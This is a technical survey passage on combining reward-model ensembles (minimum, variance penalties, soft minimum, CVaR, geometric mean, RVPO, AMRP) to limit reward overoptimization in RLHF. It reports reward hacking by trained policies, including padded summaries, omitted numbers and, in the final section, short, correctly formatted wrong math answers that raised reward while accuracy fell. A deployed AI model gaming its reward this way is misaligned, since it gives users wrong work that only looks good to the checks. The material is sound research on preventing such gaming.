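Choosing the best single model in advance would be difficult, because in one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Ensembles of four or five models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

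Some answers with high gold scores were false. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with WCO placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles from the city, and the one trained with UWO placed it 70 miles away.

### Models with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the members of an ensemble should differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. In two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering helpfully in a conversation, the reward models learned from human preferences. In the third, they learned to judge whether a summary was consistent with its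 source.

All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on held-out data, but their scores differed much more on outputs selected by optimization. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored the winner an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. Scoring with models from other runs therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain, while scoring with models from the same run removed only about half as much.

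For the main comparison, Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five, either from five pretraining runs or from one. Ensembles with different pretraining did better. The table shows how often their best-of-n choices beat an output from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 model, with n = 64 for Reddit and n = 32 for helpfulness:

| Reward | Reddit, 220M models | Reddit, 3B models | Helpfulness, 3B models |
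| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse overall than the other rules. It beat a single model in all three columns, but its gain on helpfulness was only a third of the mean's. It slightly outperformed the mean with the smallest reward models on Reddit, where noise in the individual models may matter more. The training loss included the penalty that aligns the models' zero points, so constant offsets between the models don't explain the poor results.

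In reinforcement learning, ensembles again helped but did not eliminate overoptimization. With the 220-million-parameter models on Reddit, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. Overoptimization was greater when measured with Google's PaLM 2, which had not learned from the same preferences, than with the T5 evaluator.

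### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns in the outputs that reinforcement learning had exaggerated, and found five. In the helpfulness task, the share of answers containing a list rose to about half, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

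The ensemble in these runs used the mean. But reinforcement learning on each member separately also made Reddit summaries longer and removed numbers from the factual ones, so the minimum would probably have rewarded the same changes. Its effect on lists is less clear. Policies trained on three of the five members reached a list share of about half, so the minimum might have limited their use if the other two models scored lists lower.

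Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to the distance between the policy's outputs and the training data. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but are overconfident far from the data. For example, if preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones, every model can learn that longer is better, and no training summary is long enough to contradict it.

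### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and score the results. If it scored long answers higher, a reward model that learned to do the same was correct by definition. The PaLM 2 evaluation was separate from the human preferences used for training, so learning a bias from those preferences could count as an error.

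The label noise also favoured the minimum. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the five models had no consistent false pattern to learn, and they disagreed much more from the start than they did with clean labels. By contrast, a consistent bias, such as a human preference for longer summaries, pushes every model in the same direction.

Finally, Eisenstein and colleagues tested the minimum under much weaker optimization. Best-of-64 and best-of-32 correspond to KL divergences of about 3.2 and 2.5, compared with 8.4 for best-of-12,500. A badly overrated output may be rare among 64 samples but almost certain to occur among 12,500. Reinforcement learning moved their policies much further, but the results they report for it cover the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, not the minimum.

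The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Taking the minimum worked best with small, noisy reward models under strong optimization. With larger models and mild optimization, it did more harm than good because it discards four of five scores.

### Cost and diversity

An ensemble of five reward models with 1.3 billion parameters each has 6.5 billion parameters, over four times as many as the policy in Coste and colleagues' experiments. All five must score every output. Training them takes relatively little compute if they start from one pretrained model, but pretraining each one separately requires five times the compute for the most compute-intensive stage.

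Instead of an ensemble, a developer could use the same memory for one larger reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining and one 3-billion-parameter model. The large model slightly outperformed the ensemble's minimum on both tasks. On Reddit, the ensemble's win rate was 85.0% with the mean and 84.1% with the minimum, and the large model's was 85.3%. On helpfulness, the ensemble's was 79.2% with the mean and 77.6% with the minimum, and the large model's was 77.9%. A developer who has no larger pretrained model can still use an ensemble, and Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every size they tried.

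An ensemble takes less compute when its members share most of the network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three linear scoring layers, or heads, to one language model with 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Under PPO, this reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. It also needed only one pass through the preference data, while each separate model got three. They used only three members because, they said, earlier work had found no benefit from more, although Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from a fourth.

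Heads that use the same features can't disagree much. If the shared network stayed fixed and training ran to convergence, the heads would normally all reach the same solution, because the preference loss for a linear head has no separate local minima. Their differences must come from their starting values and from stopping training before convergence. Ahmed and colleagues compared their design with an ensemble whose members all started from the same fine-tuned language model, so their result doesn't show that heads can replace models with different pretraining.

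There are several ways to make members differ, and each leaves something in common:

| Method | What differs | What members still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several heads on one network | Final scoring layer | Features and preference data |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | Scoring layer's starting values, order of examples | Pretrained model and preference data |
| Different pretraining seeds | Initial weights, sample of pretraining text | Architecture and preference data |
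| Separate subsets of the preference data | Preference pairs | Pretrained model and source of the preferences |

None of these methods changes how the raters judge. If the raters tend to favour long answers, a reward model trained with any seed or on any large subset of the data will reflect that. Removing this error requires different evidence, such as preferences from raters who check for padding.

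### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

A more recent paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports that WCO still fails when the policy moves far from the reward models' data. It used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. Its five baselines included WCO and UWO, each with four reward models. Most of the baselines overoptimized, and the paper's explanation for the ensembles is that all four models may overestimate the same unfamiliar responses. The evidence of WCO's failure consists of training curves from researchers testing a rival method, so it is a poor guide to how large the failure was.

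Dai and colleagues also measured how far a proxy's accuracy drops on unfamiliar text. They trained a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this model ruled out. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones (guessing would give 50%). Their method, BSPO, assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning. With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training. The penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it can apply even when they would all make the same mistake.

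A similar idea works for best-of-n with a single reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The prediction is less accurate on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward. The penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the response once more, so the total is comparable to that of an ensemble of two.

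Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With 512 samples per problem, the reward model alone chose a correct answer 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer samples. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 samples to 81.1%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response gave 80.3%, so the reward model contributed very little at that point. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder and more varied tasks, adding the reward to the penalty lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%, and the reward model alone scored 1.7%. The main comparison doesn't include an ensemble. Preferring typical responses can also penalize unusually good answers, because they are unfamiliar too.

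### A worst-case reward in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β shows that every policy implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels. The method can still overoptimize because its implied reward is only an estimate.

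The 2026 paper *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduced PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), which applies WCO to these implied rewards:

1. Divide the preference pairs into L subsets that don't overlap.
2. Train one policy on each subset, using a version of the DPO loss that infers slightly smaller reward gaps. The policies share a base model, and each trains only a small set of additional weights.
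3. Estimate each policy's constant for a prompt from the other subsets, and subtract it so that the implied rewards are comparable.
4. Give each output the lowest of its implied rewards.

The ideal policy for that reward gives each output a probability proportional to

min_ℓ π_ℓ(y | x) · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x))

where π_ℓ is the policy from subset ℓ and ζ_ℓ(x) comes from its constant. Suppose the constants are zero and two policies assign three answers probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The lowest values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The second answer becomes the most likely, although neither policy ranked it first.

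Text has too many possible outputs to add up their lowest values and rescale them. PEPO instead draws an output from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the output's lowest value divided by that policy's probability for it. In the example, PEPO accepts 40% of draws from the first policy, so an answer takes 2.5 draws on average. It needs more draws when the policies disagree more. The larger experiments used a faster approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time. Both versions sample from several policies and don't produce a single trained model, so PEPO suits the last stage of training but not an intermediate one.

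The paper's theorem compares PEPO with any chosen policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, PEPO's shortfall on the KL-penalized true reward is at most of the order

√( C* · e^(R_max) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N )

Here N is the number of preference pairs, |X| and |A| are the numbers of possible prompts and outputs, and R_max is the largest possible reward. C* measures how well the data cover the outputs that π* produces:

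C* = Σ_x ν(x) Σ_y π*(y | x)² / π_data(y | x)

where ν(x) is the frequency of each prompt and π_data is the distribution that the responses in the data came from. If π* always gives an answer that makes up 1% of the responses to its prompt, C* is 100. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary DPO uses the largest such value for any policy. A single answer that makes up a millionth of the responses would raise that value to a million, even if no good policy would ever choose it. Earlier versions of DPO with guarantees based on C* required knowledge of π_data, which developers lack when the responses come from another company's model.

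The theorem makes strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the setting must be *tabular*, meaning that the policy learns about each prompt and output separately, without generalizing between them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 outputs of 100 tokens, so the bound gives no usable number for a language model.

The ensemble must also have (7/2) log(|X| · |A|² / δ) members, rounded up. For one prompt, ten possible answers and a 5% chance of failure, that is 27 members. The formula corresponds to each member having roughly a one-in-four chance of not overestimating a given comparison, so the probability that all L members overestimate it is about (3/4)^L. The separate subsets make the members' sampling errors independent, which makes it possible to calculate the probability that at least one member meets the condition behind WCO. The true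 reward in the theorem is whatever reward generated the preferences, so the guarantee does not protect against biased raters.

Two or three ensemble members were enough in the experiments, which measured how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's. Under ordinary DPO, this rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while under PEPO it rose and levelled off. At its best point, PEPO reached 76.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic versions of DPO. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Adding members beyond the first few made results worse for two of the models, because each policy then had less data to learn from. To avoid this problem, Coste and colleagues had trained every reward model on all the data.

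### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

One recent result appears to count against pessimism in general. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B by DPO with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then continued with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, using three learned reward models. They measured the damage by adding up the gap between the learned reward and the share of correct answers whenever the learned reward was higher. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing β, so the most conservative starting policy had the worst result.

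Raising β restrains every departure from the starting model, including departures towards outputs that all the reward models correctly rate highly. Taking the minimum, as WCO does, lowers the reward only where the models' scores differ and doesn't limit how far the policy can move. The reinforcement learning phase used the mean of the three models' scores as the reward, so no part of the experiment used a minimum.

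The evidence itself is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three values of β on one family of models, and β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning phase, so changing it altered both phases at once. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning the learned reward was behind, and once reached about −3 million. Their formula divides accuracy by its starting value plus roughly 0.0000001, so a gap of that size could arise because the first batch contained no correct answers. They propose that a high β makes the policy's outputs less varied and therefore easier to exploit. But the three policies had nearly identical entropy, a measure of that variety, before reinforcement learning, and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that entropy rises with β.

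## Softened forms of the minimum

With five reward models, the minimum uses only the lowest score, while one large overestimate can dominate the mean even if the other four scores are accurate. Several other rules give low scores extra weight but still use the rest.

### An adversary who pays to shift weight

One such rule comes from a small game. An adversary chooses the weight q_i that each of K ensemble members gets and tries to make the weighted average score as low as possible. Moving away from equal weights costs β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

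min over q of [ Σ_i q_i r_i + β Σ_i q_i log(K q_i) ]

Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights summing to one, gives

q_i = exp(−r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/β)

Substituting these weights into the total gives the *soft minimum*:

R_β = −β log( (1/K) Σ_i exp(−r_i/β) )

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives this formula, known in finance as the entropic risk measure, for any distribution of possible rewards. If β is large, exp(−r_i/β) is close to 1 − r_i/β and the formula approaches the mean. If β is small, the lowest score has by far the largest exponential, and the formula approaches the minimum. The result is never more than β log K above the minimum, so with ten members and β = 0.1 the gap is at most 0.23.

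The adversary's weights are also the formula's derivatives, so a small increase in score r_i raises the reward by q_i times that increase. Every score therefore affects the reward, and the lowest affects it most. Policy-gradient training doesn't use these derivatives directly, but they determine how much more reward an output gets for scoring higher on one component.

The designer has to choose β in the units of the scores. In the earlier example, the mean favours the output with scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), and the minimum favours the one with scores (0.5, 0.6, 0.5). At β = 0.1, their soft minima are 0.21 and 0.52, so the second output wins clearly. At β = 1, both are 0.53, because the scores differ by less than β and the adversary hardly shifts any weight. The soft minimum also needs comparable scores, because adding a constant to one reward model's scores changes its weight, just as it can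 change which model sets the minimum.

### The variance approximation

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the soft minimum equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This is uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the equality is only approximate.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an output a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 1.44.

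| β | Soft minimum | Mean − variance/(2β) | Weight of each low score | Weight of each high score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 | 0.50 | Under 0.001 |

The approximation is good at β = 5 but too high at β = 1. Below β = 0.3 it falls under −1, which is lower than the reward from any of the ten models.

The approximation can also fall when a score rises. If the eight high scores went from 2 to 3, the soft minimum at β = 0.25 would stay at −0.60, but the approximation would drop from −1.48 to −2.92. This might be defensible in an ensemble, where growing disagreement is a warning sign. But if the components were separate criteria, such as accuracy and safety, an output could lose reward by becoming more accurate while remaining equally safe.

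*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* nevertheless recommends the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of skewness and the other finer features of the distribution that the approximation leaves out. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models, by the paper's calculation. The paper also notes that a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small.

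For simplicity, the paper also sets the adversary's β equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, although it notes that the two can differ. Coste and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.01. With β at that value, the variance multiplier would be 50 and the output in the example would get a reward of −70.6, while the exact formula would give −0.98, which is almost the minimum. Choosing the two settings separately is safer.

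Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself justify pessimism. The same paper derives a second formula from Bayesian inference, β log( (1/K) Σ_i exp(r_i/β) ), which raises the reward of uncertain outputs. For the ten scores above, it gives 1.79 at β = 1, which is more than the mean. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimization selects for outputs that the models overrate.

### Other rules between the mean and the minimum

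| Rule | Scores that affect the reward | What the designer must set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft minimum | All, the lowest most | β |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | All, but raising a high score can lower the reward | The multiple |
| Geometric mean | All, unless another score is zero | A meaningful zero for each score |
| Lower quantile | One | The quantile |
| Average of the m lowest scores | The m lowest, equally | m |
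| Sum of transformed scores | All, those below a threshold most | Threshold, slope and curvature for each score |

The **geometric mean** G of K positive scores is the K-th root of their product, so it ranks outputs in the same order as Wang and colleagues' product of probabilities. Its derivative with respect to score r_i is G/(K·r_i). For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, G is 0.3, and a small improvement to the low score raises G nine times as much as the same improvement to the high one.

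With the geometric mean, a high score can still compensate for a low one, so (0.9, 0.1) ties with (0.3, 0.3). But if one score is zero, the reward is zero, and improving the other scores doesn't raise it. A designer can avoid this by giving every score a small positive floor. Unlike the minimum, the geometric mean doesn't need scores on a common scale, because doubling one component's scores multiplies every output's reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

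How much protection a geometric mean gives depends on how the scores were made positive. ByteDance's *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses a geometric-mean reward to train a model that arranges products, videos and advertisements on a shopping page. It exponentiates the learned scores for clicks, orders and sales value, then normalizes and combines them. Without the normalization, the geometric mean of the exponentials would rank pages the same way as the ordinary mean of the original scores. In live tests, sales value per user rose by 2.63%, but the new system also differed from the old one in many other ways.

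*GTAlign* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by training language models on a score for the user's welfare, a score for what it calls the model's welfare, a linear combination of the two, or a Cobb–Douglas function of the two, which is a weighted geometric mean. The Cobb–Douglas reward led to the highest social welfare, improving it by an average of 7.2% across tasks.

A **lower quantile** uses, for example, the second-lowest of ten scores instead of the lowest. One broken reward model that rates everything at −100 then has no effect on outputs that the other nine score normally. But the reward can jump when the chosen rank changes by one. For the ensemble with eight scores of 2 and two of −1, the second-lowest score is −1 and the third-lowest is 2.

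The **average of the lowest *m* scores** changes more gradually. In the same ensemble, the average of the lowest two is −1, of the lowest three 0, and of the lowest five 0.8. It also corresponds to an adversary who can shift weight between members without penalty but can't give any member more than 1/*m* of the total. It protects less against a broken model than a quantile does, because a score of −100 would enter the average.

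Statisticians call this average the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and they often apply it to outcomes instead of components. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximizes the average reward of a policy's worst responses. If each response's reward is a mean over criteria, an unsafe but otherwise excellent response may not be among the worst, so CVaR over responses doesn't prevent high scores on some criteria from offsetting a low score on another.

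### Comparing the rules on synthetic molecules

*Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner, 2026) applied CVaR to the components themselves. A GFlowNet is a generative model that learns to produce each candidate with probability proportional to a function of its reward. The method is intended for drug design, where a molecule may have to bind to all of a protein's several shapes. The components are the molecule's scores on these shapes, weighted by how often the protein takes each one.

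Those frequencies are uncertain, so the reward has two settings. One is the share of the weight that counts as the worst scores, and the other is how far an adversary may change the frequencies. To compute exact results, they used invented scores for 1,024 candidates and varied the requirements. The table gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would produce a candidate that meets them, followed by the effective number of distinct candidates:

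| Requirement | CVaR with uncertain weights | Minimum | Geometric mean | Desirability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bind to every shape | 0.370 / 145 | 0.370 / 145 | 0.256 / 157 | 0.365 / 62 |
| Bind well enough to some, avoid others | 0.752 / 10 | 0.752 / 10 | 0.233 / 42 | 0.254 / 22 |
| Never bind to certain shapes | 0.433 / 153 | 0.434 / 153 | 0.317 / 165 | 0.502 / 52 |
| Bind to groups of shapes | 0.102 / 29 | 0.111 / 29 | 0.052 / 32 | 0.051 / 18 |

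Desirability, an older rule from industrial statistics, converts each score to a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the results. It treats all scores above an upper limit as equally good, which concentrates probability on fewer candidates.

The geometric mean, which lets high rewards make up for low ones, had a lower success probability than the minimum in every row. CVaR gave almost the same results as the minimum, so softening brought no measurable benefit at the settings in the table. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner explain that the measure of success requires every shape to pass, regardless of how common it is. A designer who cares more about common shapes would still have reason to prefer the weighted rule.

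The two settings were largely interchangeable. In the second task, the weighted mean gave a success probability of 0.058 in a separate comparison. Adjusting only the share of worst scores raised it to 0.547, and adjusting only the uncertainty about the weights raised it to 0.511. The most cautious combination reached 0.601 but produced about a third fewer distinct candidates.

Strict rules also made training harder. In that task, CVaR and the minimum gave the same tiny reward to 89.6% of all candidates, compared with 38.7% for the geometric mean. A GFlowNet trained only on its own samples under such a flat reward could settle on a poor solution. Adding training examples from other sources prevented this.

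### Transforming each score before adding

Another approach keeps the sum but makes low scores count for more. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a utility function from economics. With the settings that they chose, it is

- u(r) = log(r − τ + 1) if r is above the threshold τ
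- u(r) = b(r − τ) if r is at or below it

With τ = 0 and b = 2, an extra point of score is worth 2 below the threshold, 1 just above it and 0.5 at a score of 1. A third setting, the curvature, controls how quickly this value declines. The Inada reward transformation is named after conditions in economics under which an extra unit becomes infinitely valuable as the supply approaches zero. The straight line below the threshold lacks this property, so higher scores on other rewards can still offset a low one at a fixed rate.

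Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2B with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness score, so two points of helpfulness could offset one point of harmlessness below the threshold. A larger Gemma model then compared the answers with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. In the table, a tie counts as half a win:

| Transform of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
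| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of 2 below the threshold, logarithm above | 61% | 52% |
| Slope of 1 below, logarithm above | 57% | 27% |
| Slope of 2 below, no change above | 57% | 59% |

The paper also reports a 75% win rate for harmlessness, which excludes the 55% of comparisons that ended in a tie. The last version has a slightly higher average over the two columns than the first, so the logarithm may not be necessary. With a slope of 1, the policy often evaded questions. This is surprising because evasion is a way of avoiding harm, and a lower slope penalizes harm less. The results are sensitive to the settings, which are therefore hard to choose without trying several.

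### Geometric mean and soft minimum in C-MORAL

*C-MORAL* trained language models to improve a molecule's weak properties while keeping its good ones within a tolerance. One version used GRPO with the geometric mean. The other followed GDPO, which turns each property's scores into z-scores within the group before combining them. Z-scores can be negative, which leaves the geometric mean undefined, so this version used a soft minimum, −log Σ_p exp(−A_p), where A_p is the z-score for property p.

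The models started from a version of Mistral 7B that had already learned the task from examples. The table shows the share of molecules for which the model met all the improvement and stability requirements:

| Training | With GRPO | With GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean (GRPO) or soft minimum (GDPO) | 39.7% | 37.3% |
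| The same, with rescaled scores | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Training on the arithmetic mean produced a worse model than no reinforcement learning. The rescaling in the last row passes each property through a sigmoid curve centred on its target, so reaching any target earns 0.5. The comparison doesn't include the arithmetic mean of rescaled scores, and rescaling could have prevented some of the arithmetic mean's failures.

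Neither softened rule was consistently better. With Llama instead of Mistral, the soft minimum had a higher success rate on familiar combinations of properties (43.4% versus 40.3%) but a lower one on new combinations (35.6% versus 37.2%). The two versions also normalize scores differently, so the rule alone may not explain these gaps. The same software calculated the rewards and evaluated the final molecules, so the success rates would not show whether the models had learned to exploit its errors.

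### Changing the softness during training

Adjusting a soft minimum during training goes back at least to work on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. In *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016) trained a generator against as many as five discriminators. The generator minimizes a loss, so the largest of the discriminators' losses V_i corresponds to the minimum reward. They softened this maximum by averaging the losses with weights proportional to exp(λV_i), which gives the ordinary mean at λ = 0 and approaches the maximum as λ grows.

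They worried that the harshest discriminator would reject everything an untrained generator produced, which would show it what to avoid but not what to produce. They therefore let training adjust λ along with the generator and added a small incentive to increase λ. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, λ first fell and then rose. This version scored 0.127 on their comparison measure, against 0.007 for the mean and −0.034 for the maximum. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the mean did best, scoring 0.180, against 0.122 for the adjustable version with five discriminators.

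Their weighted average differs from the soft minimum because it leaves out the adversary's KL penalty. For the ensemble with eight scores of 2 and two of −1, the weighted average is −0.50 at λ = 1, while the soft minimum is 0.43. The weighted average can also fall when a high score rises. If the eight scores of 2 rose to 2.5, it would drop to −0.62.

### RVPO

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, combined a gradually hardening soft minimum with GRPO-style training. Like GDPO, their method, reward-variance policy optimization, first converts each criterion's scores to z-scores Z_j within the group of responses. GDPO then averages the M z-scores, whereas RVPO computes

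A = −(1/k) log( (1/M) Σ_j exp(−k Z_j) )

Here k corresponds to 1/β, so a small k gives GDPO's average and a large k gives the lowest z-score.

In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions for 300 steps, with groups of 16 responses and k rising from 0.5 to 2. Each question had between 5 and 17 criteria, and GPT-4o mini judged whether a response met them. They tested the models every 50 steps on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with its own grading criteria. Each entry shows the best score during training and then the final score, averaged over five runs:

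| Reward | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| Mean of z-scores (GDPO) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance of z-scores | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| Lowest z-score | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
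| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

Every method's score declined before the end of training, and RVPO's main advantage was a smaller decline. Its best scores were close to those of the strongest alternative: equal for the 3B model, 0.001 lower for the 7B model and 0.011 higher for the 14B model. Final scores varied a lot between runs. For the 14B model, their standard deviation was 0.044 with RVPO and 0.077 with the lowest z-score.

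The schedule for k was difficult to choose. In single runs with the 7B model, raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. Montero and colleagues chose the first schedule partly because of this result, on the same benchmark they used for the final comparison. It averaged 0.152 over five new runs.

On a second task, calling software tools, RVPO learned the required format faster than GDPO but didn't end up more accurate. Both averaged 71.9% with a 1.5B model, and with a 3B model RVPO scored 80.4% and GDPO 80.7%.

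Converting scores to z-scores changes which criterion is lowest. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses meet an easy criterion and only one meets a hard criterion. A response that fails both gets a z-score of −3.87 on the easy criterion and −0.26 on the hard one, so the easy criterion is its lowest. RVPO can therefore penalize unusual failures more than common ones, even though its stated purpose is to draw attention to weak criteria.

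Measurements from the 3B runs fit this explanation. Montero and colleagues tracked the criterion that the model was consistently worst at. It received 0.92 times an equal share of the weight when the reward was the lowest z-score, and 1.01 times with RVPO. Neither rule concentrated weight on it, so the better HealthBench scores probably have another cause.

A further test made the judge's verdicts on that criterion random by flipping each one with a probability of 50%. The criterion's weight rose to 2.10 times an equal share under the lowest z-score, but only to 1.19 times under RVPO. The soft minimum thus limited the influence of a useless score, although it couldn't detect that the score was useless. HealthBench results changed by no more than 0.008 in either direction. The added errors didn't depend on the responses' content, so the test doesn't cover a judge with a consistent bias that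 the policy could learn to exploit.

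## The minimum over different quality criteria

The medical criteria in the RVPO experiments measured different qualities. Taking the minimum over such criteria is a value judgement that strength in one quality should not make up for weakness in another, whereas taking it over an ensemble gives a cautious estimate of one hidden quantity. Experiments can show how training on the minimum affects a policy, but not whether that value judgement suits a given task.

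A weighted sum always lets a gain on some criterion make up for a loss on another. If accuracy has weight 2 and clarity has weight 1, a gain of 0.2 in clarity offsets a loss of 0.1 in accuracy. With pass-or-fail criteria, a designer can protect one criterion by giving it more weight than all the others combined. If one of ten criteria has weight 10 and the rest have weight 1, an output that meets only the heavy criterion scores 10, and one that fails only that criterion scores 9. But no weights can protect every criterion this way, because two criteria can't each outweigh the other. Fan and colleagues therefore separate weighting, which rescales each criterion's contribution, from aggregation, which determines how the scores combine.

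### Higher reward, lower accuracy

Compensation between scores can damage training even when every score is valid. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Each response's reward was the sum of three scores from 0 to 1, for giving a correct final answer, using the required format and staying within a length budget. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2.

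The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers. Such a response scores 0 for correctness and 1 each for length and format, so it gets a total reward of 2, twice that of a correct answer that misses the length and format targets. A strict minimum would give it 0.

The table shows average scores on three sets of test problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with each row's mean and lowest score added:

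| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 25.6 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 37.5 |
| More weight on low-scoring rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 | 43.5 |
| More weight on improving rewards | 51.1 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 51.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 60.7 |

AMRP (adaptive multi-reward projection), Yuan and colleagues' own method, gives more weight to a reward whose average is low, unstable or no longer improving. Of the four trained models, the AMRP model has the lowest mean score but the highest minimum, so how good the method is depends on whether good formatting can make up for wrong answers.

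AMRP still adds up weighted scores and applies the same weights to every response in a batch, so a wrong answer can still earn reward for its format. Yuan and colleagues did not test a minimum, which would have removed the shortcut but also given nothing to correct answers in the wrong format. If correctness and format were independent, only about 14% of the untrained model's test answers would satisfy both, and many groups would contain no answer that did.

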